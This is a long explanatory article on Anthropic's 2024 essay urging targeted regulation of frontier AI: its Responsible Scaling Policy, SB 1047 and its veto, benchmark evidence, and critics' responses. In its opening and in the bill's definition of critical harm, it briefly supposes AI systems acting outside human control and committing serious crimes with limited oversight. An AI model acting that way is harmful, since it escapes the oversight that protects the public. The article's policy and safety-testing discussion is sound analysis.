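# Anthropic's "The Case for Targeted Regulation" (October 2024)

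## Anthropic's safety policy and the California bill, 2023 to September 2024

*The Case for Targeted Regulation* is an essay published on 31 October 2024 by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude. In it, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and offered its own safety policy as a prototype for law. These are risks of mass casualties or very large damage, caused either by someone misusing a model to make a weapon or by an AI system acting outside human control. Anthropic had worked under its policy for a year by then. A month before the essay came out, the governor of California had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required something close to that policy.

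### How a Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. A rewritten version took effect on 15 October 2024, sixteen days before the essay was published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) centres on if-then rules. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance. If a model reaches it, the company must move to a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard. Each standard combines deployment safeguards against misuse by the model's users with security safeguards against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

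In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background was an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model with this ability needed ASL-3 protections, which were deployment safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security that protects the model's weights from non-state attackers. Another threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks because it did not think it was clear where to set one, but it committed to keep assessing the danger.

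Anthropic undertook to run a full assessment against the thresholds whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. "Notably more capable" meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computation with improvements in algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar gains. Unless the company could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, upgrade the safeguards and test again in case even ASL-3 was too weak. Anthropic judged its own compliance, though staff could report breaches anonymously to an internal Responsible Scaling Officer. The company conceded in the essay that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify that it or any other developer was keeping to its plan.

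Other developers had similar voluntary policies by mid-2024. In a letter about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) named OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from the smaller company Magic, and noted that sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit that May to publish such plans.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill with three co-sponsoring groups, including the Center for AI Safety. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than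 $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model had its own duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), which was similar to an RSP. The SSP had to describe the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure, and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed the protocol. The developer would have published a redacted copy and given the state's Attorney General the full version on request. Besides requiring a plan, the bill would have obliged developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

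Critical harm had a narrow definition:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

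From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and court orders. Civil penalties would have applied where a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation would have carried a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 per cent.

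### Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024

The version before the Assembly in July was tougher. It required "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, created a new agency called the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek large penalties even when no harm had occurred. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's lead for state and local policy, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, under the heading "support if amended". Anthropic did not support the bill as written, but promised to if the committee accepted all its amendments. If the committee accepted only some, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

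Anthropic told Wicks that models capable of catastrophic harm were probably coming in the near future and that private firms had too little incentive to manage the risk. But it opposed pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before any harm has occurred, because of its own experience with the RSP. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic reasoned that if the people who wrote such a policy could not get it right the first time, an agency with no experience of building frontier models might well write the wrong practices into law.

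In place of pre-harm enforcement Anthropic proposed a deterrence model with three parts:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would police honesty only: whether a company had published its SSP and told the truth about following it.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its SSP had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, even where someone else had misused the model.

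The detailed amendments were slightly stronger than this summary, since they also let the state step in against imminent catastrophic risks and against a company that failed to implement its own SSP.

Anthropic called the third part the core of the proposal. It said no court would blame a laptop maker for an attack a terrorist planned on a laptop, because the maker could not have prevented it. But developers can train an AI model to refuse destructive requests, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

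Critics on the forum LessWrong examined the proposal within days. The post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* pointed out that the right to sue over a grossly inadequate safety plan was the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe rather than punishing one. Its author acknowledged that this power could impose unjustified costs, and was unsure whether the bill as a whole was good. A commenter argued that a developer worth $5 billion has reason to avoid causing $1 billion of damage, because it can pay for all of it. In a $400 billion catastrophe, the same developer could pay for little more than 1 per cent of the damage, so liability for the rest would not deter it. The commenter noted that operators of nuclear plants pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. The objection applies most strongly to the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to address, and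 Anthropic's letter answered it only with the exception for imminent risks. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance.

### The August amendments and the letter to Newsom

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Comparing that list and the final text with the July letter shows how far the bill met Anthropic's requests.

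| Issue | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm | Available for any violation | Only for a missing or ignored SSP, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat; court orders still available more widely |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | SSP quality as a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care" as a standing duty, with SSP quality as one factor |
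| Frontier Model Division | New agency | Abolition | Abolished; main duties moved to the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Uniform pricing for computing and models | Included | Removal | Removed |
| Penalty of perjury | Included | Removal | Removed |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Included | Removal | Kept |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers contractors' staff | Direct employees only, on SSP matters | Still covers contractors' staff, with lighter duties for contractors |

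Some press accounts made the concession sound larger than it was. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Under the final text, the Attorney General could still seek penalties for an imminent threat and could ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm occurred.

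On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the new bill. Anthropic (2024) placed it "halfway between" Anthropic's version and the original, and judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Amodei thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden. He singled out as a benefit the duty to have an SSP and be truthful about it, since some companies still had no such policy, others had been vague, and nothing stopped companies from misleading the public about their test results. He also valued the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its SSP, and expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

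Amodei's remaining worries were mostly that pre-harm enforcement could return indirectly. The Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its open-ended duty of reasonable care, so formally optional guidance might become a requirement in practice. Amodei also thought the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred could lead to overreach, though Calvin stressed in his overview that Californian courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill also still contained the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower rules. Amodei thought all of these burdens were manageable if the state applied the law judiciously, and he closed with general principles for regulation that Anthropic would return to in the essay.

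He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in the August letter. Its subject line gave only the bill's number and author, whereas the July letter's subject line had stated Anthropic's position.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it on 29 August. The votes were 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which described events from the supporters' side. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed it.

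Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection, in his message to the Senate, was that it regulated models by size (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

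Newsom conceded several points to the bill's supporters. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. These concessions led supporters to doubt his stated reasons for the veto. Astral Codex Ten observed that opponents had demanded assurances that small models would be exempt, so nobody in the debate had wanted the coverage of small models that Newsom now found missing. It attributed the veto to investors and donors with influence over the governor. That attribution is a partisan's inference, but industry did lobby the governor's office heavily while the bill was on his desk, as the public broadcaster KQED reported.

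### The dispute over Anthropic's part

Observers disagreed about whether Anthropic had supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten counted the company as a supporter that had "dithered" first. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had declined to support or oppose the final text, which is closer to what Amodei wrote.

On the favourable reading, Anthropic took a bill with little chance of becoming law and made it workable. Wiener said that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the political scientist Christian Grose thought some of the changes might help the bill pass. Anthropic also went further than OpenAI, Google or Meta, none of which judged that the amended bill would do more good than harm. But nobody can show that the concessions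 were necessary. The Senate had passed the stronger version almost unanimously, and on the day of the amendments eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking for a veto.

The hostile reading is that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to weaken the bill and then supported it only half-heartedly. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the final bill was "watered down" and mainly symbolic. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill, saw the amendments as an attempt to appease a couple of leading AI companies, one that did not address the worries of academics and open-source developers. Anthropic's own timetable lends the critics some support. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse could be one to three years away and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, so the misuse could come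 before the rules.

The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill is partly right. Anthropic asked for less state power before a disaster and largely got it, although the audits, the duty of care and the power to seek court orders all survived in stronger forms than it wanted. The charge that its support was lukewarm is harder to dismiss, because an outright endorsement would have done the company little harm once it had concluded that the bill was probably worth having. An endorsement may not have changed Newsom's decision, though. He objected to the size threshold, which Anthropic had accepted from the start, and did not mention enforcement before harm occurs. By the end of October, after the bill had failed, Anthropic was describing its position more favorably, writing in the essay that it had been "positive about it overall".

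## What the essay argued and proposed

Anthropic published the essay 32 days after Newsom's veto and five days before the US presidential election, which the essay did not mention. Anthropic gave governments eighteen months to act, until the end of April 2026, and wanted lawmakers, companies and safety advocates to agree on a regulatory framework within the next year.

### The argument

Anthropic reasoned in five steps:

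1. AI models are improving fast at mathematics, science and coding, and companies see further progress in systems they have not yet announced.
2. The same general abilities help people who want to attack computer systems or make CBRN weapons, so the potential for misuse rises as models improve.
3. If governments delay, they may end up with "knee-jerk" rules that hold back progress and still fail to prevent harm.
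4. A year under the RSP shows that a company can match its safeguards to the danger and stay competitive.
5. Voluntary policies are not enough, because outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps its promises.

In the third step, Anthropic appealed to people who dislike regulation, arguing that they have the most to lose from laws written in a panic. It gave no historical example of such a law, so this claim is only a prediction.

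Anthropic did not explain why it chose eighteen months. But it said it had warned, about a year earlier, that frontier models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years. That means between late 2025 and late 2026, and the eighteen-month deadline falls in the middle of that period.

For the fourth step, Anthropic relied on its own experience. It wrote that the RSP had led it to hire for security and for its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The policy had also made staff turn abstract worries into specific threat models, or accounts of who might cause harm and how. These improvements in effort and organisation do not show that an RSP prevents catastrophes. Because all its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic also had little basis for saying how much the ASL-3 safeguards would hurt a company commercially.

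### The evidence that capabilities were rising

To show progress relevant to cyberattacks, Anthropic cited SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real problems reported in open-source software projects and checks their code changes with automatic tests. The scores Anthropic gave rose from 1.96 per cent for Claude 2 in October 2023 to 13.5 per cent for Cognition's Devin in March 2024, and then to 49 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Devin is a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps.

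These scores come from different versions of the test. Claude 2's score is from the original benchmark, which has 2,294 problems. Devin attempted a random quarter of them and solved 79 out of 570, or 13.86 per cent according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), slightly above the essay's figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had judged solvable. Anthropic explained this elsewhere but not in the essay.

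The essay's series makes progress look steeper than it was because it changes from the original SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original and 33.2 per cent on Verified. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained in the same proportion, it would have scored about 24 per cent on the original, though this is a rough guess from one other model. Verified is arguably the fairer test, since it leaves out problems that nobody could solve from the description given.

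The software around the models also changed. Claude 2 worked from files that a separate search program had picked out, while Devin and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could explore the code, run it and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on another subset ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on this surrounding software. Part of the rise therefore came from better tools rather than better models. This distinction matters less for safety, because attackers can use better tools too. A more basic limitation is that the scores measure how well models repair software, which is different from attacking it. Anthropic gave no figures for attacks and reported only that its Frontier Red Team had found that current models could help with a broad range of attack-related tasks.

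On CBRN risks, Anthropic cited GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. Scores on its hardest section rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 59.4 per cent in June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 77.3 per cent in September 2024 (OpenAI's o1). Human experts scored 81.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's results by subject, and the model scored 92.8 per cent in physics but only 69.2 per cent in biology and 64.7 per cent in chemistry. The overall figure therefore overstates o1's performance in the two subjects that matter most for biological and chemical weapons.

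Anthropic also quoted the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, as saying that several models had expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. AISI (2024) had asked the models more than 600 questions written by experts, and the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The questions were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

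Anthropic acknowledged that knowing science is different from being able to make a weapon. It wrote that uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools such as a search engine, was still "relatively small" but growing rapidly. The essay included no measurements of uplift, so its case for urgency depended on the trend continuing and on higher test scores leading to an increase in what a would-be attacker can do.

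### Where these measures stand in 2026

Models have since come close to the maximum score on both benchmarks. By September 2026, the best scores in rankings by Vals AI, a company that tests models, were 97 per cent on *SWE-bench Verified* and 95.45 per cent on *GPQA Diamond*, the hardest section of GPQA. Vals AI no longer runs either benchmark on new releases.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so each had seen part of the test during training. A score of 97 per cent leaves only 15 failures,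 so the top model passed most of the flawed problems, probably with help from what it had already seen. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

Code can also pass the tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

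Direct measures of cyber ability support Anthropic's forecast better than SWE-bench does. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent. In 2025 AISI tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. The essay predicted that the next generation of models would be more effective because they could plan over long, multi-step tasks. By May 2026 AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

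The evidence on biology is mixed. Models now far exceed PhD holders on AISI's private biology questions, although AISI puts the experts' own average at only 40 to 50 per cent. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, Hong and colleagues found that AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026).

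The two findings are compatible, since writing a good procedure is easier than carrying it out. But the trial measured something closer to what Anthropic meant by uplift, and it tested models released more than six months after the essay. Uplift for complete beginners probably grew more slowly at first than Anthropic expected. The trial can't show how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help.

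### The three elements

Anthropic listed three elements that any good law would need, but it did not draft a bill. It said that it was "not wedded" to any particular way of providing those elements.

The first is transparency. Companies would have to adopt and publish a policy like an RSP that describes, at a high level, their capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. They would also have to publish risk evaluations for every new generation of AI systems, and there should be "some mechanism" to verify that what they publish is accurate. Anthropic did not say who would do the checking, or what would happen to a company that published nothing or lied. These gaps are surprising because the lack of outside verification was Anthropic's main reason for wanting a law.

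The second element is an incentive to have good policies, since a company could be perfectly open about a weak one. Anthropic suggested four kinds of mechanism:

- Regulators could list the threat models that a policy must address, subject to a standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies.
- Regulators could specify the standards that a policy must meet.
- The government could ask companies about their policies, compare them, and hold a company to account if its policy were obviously below the best practice of others.
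- The law could encourage safe practices indirectly, by means that Anthropic did not name.

Anthropic said it was unsure which mechanism would work best but felt strongly that any mechanism should be flexible, because good practice was still changing. Amodei later connected this difficulty with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

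The third element is simplicity and focus. The rules should be easy to understand and impose no burden unrelated to catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the cause of preventing such risk would be for people to associate necessary rules with pointless ones. This element limits the other two and adds no protection itself. Verification and standards both need staff, paperwork and procedures, but Anthropic did not discuss the tension between these needs and simplicity.

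All three elements had appeared in Amodei's August letter to Newsom, in the same order. The differences are clearest when the essay is compared with both that letter and the July one.

| Issue | July letter | August letter | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking what companies publish | State acts against missing plans and false statements | Mechanism left open | "Some mechanism", not named |
| State control over a plan's contents | None | Perhaps later, as the industry matures | Possible now, as one option |
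| Liability after a catastrophe | Core of the proposal | One of three options, with private regulators and insurance | Not mentioned |

In August, Anthropic still named liability, alongside insurance regulation and private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. The October essay didn't name liability, though its "indirect" incentives could include it, and Anthropic didn't explain the change. Anthropic said it wanted a proposal that "a critical mass of stakeholders" could support, and leaving out liability would make that easier. The essay was, however, more open than the letters had been to state control over the contents of safety plans.

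### A weak policy under each mechanism

An imaginary company publishes a two-page safety policy that commits it to test new models for "severe biological risks" and to apply "appropriate measures" if it finds any. The policy does not define a severe risk or list any measures. The company's staff question a new model for an afternoon, conclude that there is no severe risk, publish a short account of what they did, and release the model.

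A law that required only transparency would probably allow this. The company has a policy, has published its evaluation and has told the truth about both. A verifier could confirm every statement without learning whether the model is dangerous. A strict regulator might object that the policy contains no real threshold, but the phrase "severe biological risks" could well satisfy a duty to describe thresholds in general terms. Publication would still let outsiders see how thin the policy was and criticise it.

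Each of the incentives would change the outcome differently:

- If regulators listed threat models, the company would have to deal with a specific danger, such as a person with little training trying to make a pathogen. A policy that ignored this danger would fail. One that addressed it with a feeble test might pass, depending on how strictly the regulator read "reasonableness".
- If regulators set standards, they could require a defined threshold, a minimum amount of testing and safeguards that withstand persistent misuse. The company would have to rewrite its policy. This is the most direct remedy, but it works only if the regulator knows which tests are worth requiring.
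- If the government compared policies, this one would come out near the bottom. The company might improve it to avoid embarrassment, but a company that did not care about its reputation would change only if the government could also penalise it.
- If the law relied on liability, nothing would happen on the day of release. After a catastrophe, victims could argue that the company had fallen short of best practice, and the prospect of paying might make it more careful beforehand. Compulsory insurance could work sooner, since an insurer might charge more or refuse cover.

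Liability has a particular weakness in this case. In July, Anthropic had presented it as attractive to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. If our imaginary company is careless because it thinks the danger is science fiction, the threat of a future lawsuit will do little to change its behaviour.

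Only the mechanisms that act before a disaster would reliably change this company's policy, and they need someone with the authority to reject the policy or penalize the company for it. In the essay, Anthropic allowed for such authority, which it had resisted during the debate over SB 1047, but did not decide who should hold it.

### Anthropic's answers to objections

The essay ended by answering questions that Anthropic had heard from sceptics. One was whether states or Congress should act. Anthropic preferred a federal law because it would be uniform, could draw on federal expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. But Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, so it recommended working on both levels, with state law as a backstop. Anthropic (2025) gave much the same reason for endorsing SB 53, a later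 Californian bill.

This is a sensible plan for someone who expects danger within two years. Its treatment of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is less careful. Anthropic noted that federal rules could preempt state ones, but it did not say how strong the federal rules would have to be first. A weak federal law could override a stronger state law, and Anthropic proposed no safeguard against that.

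The essay argued against regulating AI by use case, in effect answering Newsom's criticism that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Anthropic pointed out that companies sell assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT as general products. Because the same assistant can summarise a document or, in principle, help with a weapon, Anthropic argued that it makes more sense to regulate the safety measures in the underlying model. It accepted that distinctions by use might suit business customers who build a model into their own products, but said that most of those products also let users interact with the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later described frontier models in similar terms, as "highly generalizable" systems that could help cure a disease or design a pandemic.

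Anthropic has the stronger argument on catastrophic misuse. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, and a rule for hospitals or banks would never apply. Its answer to Newsom's other worry, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, is weaker. Anthropic argued that base models are the easiest thing to track because they need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. That holds for the first model to reach a given ability, but cheaper models later match it. In Vals AI's September 2026 ranking, the comparatively small Qwen 3.8 27B scored 86 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, far above the 49 per cent that Anthropic had cited in 2024, though exposure to the test in training may have inflated the newer score. The essay set no size threshold, and rules based on measured abilities could in principle catch a dangerous small model, but only if somebody knew it existed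 and tested it.

On innovation, Anthropic admitted that all regulation imposes some burden, and it aimed to reduce risk greatly while keeping that burden small. Quick tests would identify models that could not cause a catastrophe, and those would face no further delay. Anthropic added that its safety research had often benefited AI science more broadly, and that better security protects a company's trade secrets as well as the public. The argument is plausible for a company with Anthropic's resources. But Anthropic did not estimate the burden, and a new entrant would have to hire teams that Anthropic had already built.

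Anthropic's last answer concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company wanted the law to judge them by measured risk, without favouring or penalising them as a class. If open release created special dangers, for instance because users can retrain the model on new data, the law should give developers a reason to address them. The principle is fair, but a law modelled on the RSP would not be neutral in practice. Above the CBRN threshold, the RSP requires a company to keep a model's weights from non-state attackers, which is impossible once the weights are published. A strict copy of the RSP would therefore effectively ban open release above that threshold, though it would treat open and closed models the same below it.

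## How critics and supporters responded

The essay drew little public reaction. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes for Regulations as Britain Launches AI Testing Platform* and other technology news reports repeated the eighteen-month deadline and the benchmark scores. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the essay got 5 points, according to Plushcap's *Content Deep Dive*. A LessWrong post linking to it, *Anthropic—The case for targeted regulation*, has no comments on the mirror site GreaterWrong, although the July letter on SB 1047 had started an argument on LessWrong within days. The approaching presidential election and the lack of a bill to debate may each explain some of the silence.

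The day after the essay appeared, Shakeel Hashim summarised its advice in his AI newsletter, Transformer, and called all of it "pretty sensible". Most of the criticism came in a burst of posts on X.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Anthropic had argued that the law should regulate models because one assistant can serve almost any purpose. The writer Rohit Krishnan objected that computers are general-purpose too, so generality does not justify regulating the model rather than its use. The AI researcher François Chollet had made a similar point a year earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). Chollet thought that reckless applications and monopolistic behaviour might need rules, but that the technology did not need them any more than databases or transistors do.

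Krishnan is right that generality alone does not make Anthropic's case. The case also depends on the premise in Anthropic's July letter that developers can train models to refuse destructive requests. Someone planning mass murder will ignore a rule about permitted uses, so if a model supplies expertise that this person lacks, its developer may be the only party able to withhold it.

How much this matters depends on how much expertise models add and how well their refusals hold up. Krishnan had the stronger argument about the models on sale in 2024, but the essay's case was about the models that would come next. Three weeks after the essay, Amodei told a San Francisco conference that current models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*).

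Dean Ball, a policy writer who welcomed the veto of SB 1047, argued in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that regulating uses can also be more burdensome than regulating models. He noted that American policy counts casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure", and expected rules for "high stakes" uses to spread across the economy in the same way. Businesses bidding for Californian state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Rules for uses could affect almost every business that adopts the technology, not just the handful of developers that a rule for frontier models would affect.

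### Complaints from the safety side

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the essay's urgency but wished Anthropic had supported SB 1047 more fully. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had been "ambivalent" about the bill. That word fits the 2024 letters better than the essay's more favourable description, and it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint.

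Hashim later became more critical too, asking in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* why Amodei's policy proposals were "so timid" if Amodei believed that extreme danger was close. Hashim feared that the mismatch would let people dismiss the warnings as hype. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was harsher still about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted that year.

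Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, preferred liability combined with insurance. This approach does not need a regulator who knows which tests to require. An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for poor ones. If insurance is compulsory, a developer cannot rely on bankruptcy to avoid paying for a disaster.

However, insurers limit what they will pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $400 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $10 million a year and sets the premium to match, so the developer pays for about a fortieth of the risk it creates. Insurers would also have to guess the probability, since they have no record of AI catastrophes. For the largest catastrophes, liability with insurance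 would therefore need to supplement safety rules rather than replace them.

### What regulatory capture means

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the essay a "naked grab for regulatory capture". Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reported that he had made the same general charge earlier, comparing large companies seeking AI regulation to bootleggers, the smugglers who profited when the United States banned alcohol. Andreessen had a financial interest of his own, since his firm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

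The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The usual example is established companies supporting strict licensing because it keeps newcomers out.

Later researchers widened the idea of regulatory capture to include rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes lobbying for a law that serves the public interest, as well as harmful laws that industry did nothing to bring about.

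Evidence could support the charge against Anthropic by showing either that rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, or that Anthropic got rules weakened to suit itself.

There is some evidence that the law would have burdened Anthropic less than some of its competitors. Anthropic proposed a law modelled on its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so it had already done much of the work of complying. The essay also mentioned no exemption for small companies. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, so the law would have done little to hold back Anthropic's strongest competitors. Anthropic was then a $19 billion start-up competing with much larger companies, not the dominant firm that Stigler's theory describes. Developers of open-weight models had more to fear, since a law that strictly copied the RSP would have stopped them from releasing their most dangerous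 models but still allowed Anthropic to sell access to its own.

The evidence that Anthropic weakened rules is stronger, because it asked for less enforcement before harm occurred in SB 1047 and largely got it. Specialists also worried most about this kind of capture. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the changes never took effect, and it is debatable whether they made the bill worse for the public.

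The essay could not itself be regulatory capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because no government had acted on it. They warned that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is ongoing. They also doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusers, citing Andreessen as an example.

Andreessen, however, accused Anthropic of a "grab", which is an attempt. The essay was certainly an attempt to set the agenda, which experts mentioned in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other form of industry influence. That does not make it dishonest, because Anthropic could sincerely believe that its policy was a good model for the law and also stand to gain if lawmakers adopted it. Lawmakers can guard against Anthropic's self-interest without deciding whether the company was sincere, by getting technical advice from people the industry does not pay. Wei and colleagues recommended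 building up that expertise in government and civil society.

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

The Trump administration took up the charge in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Platformer reported his remarks in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. After Amodei opposed a plan later that year to ban state AI laws for ten years, the libertarian magazine Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accused him of seeking obstacles for his rivals.

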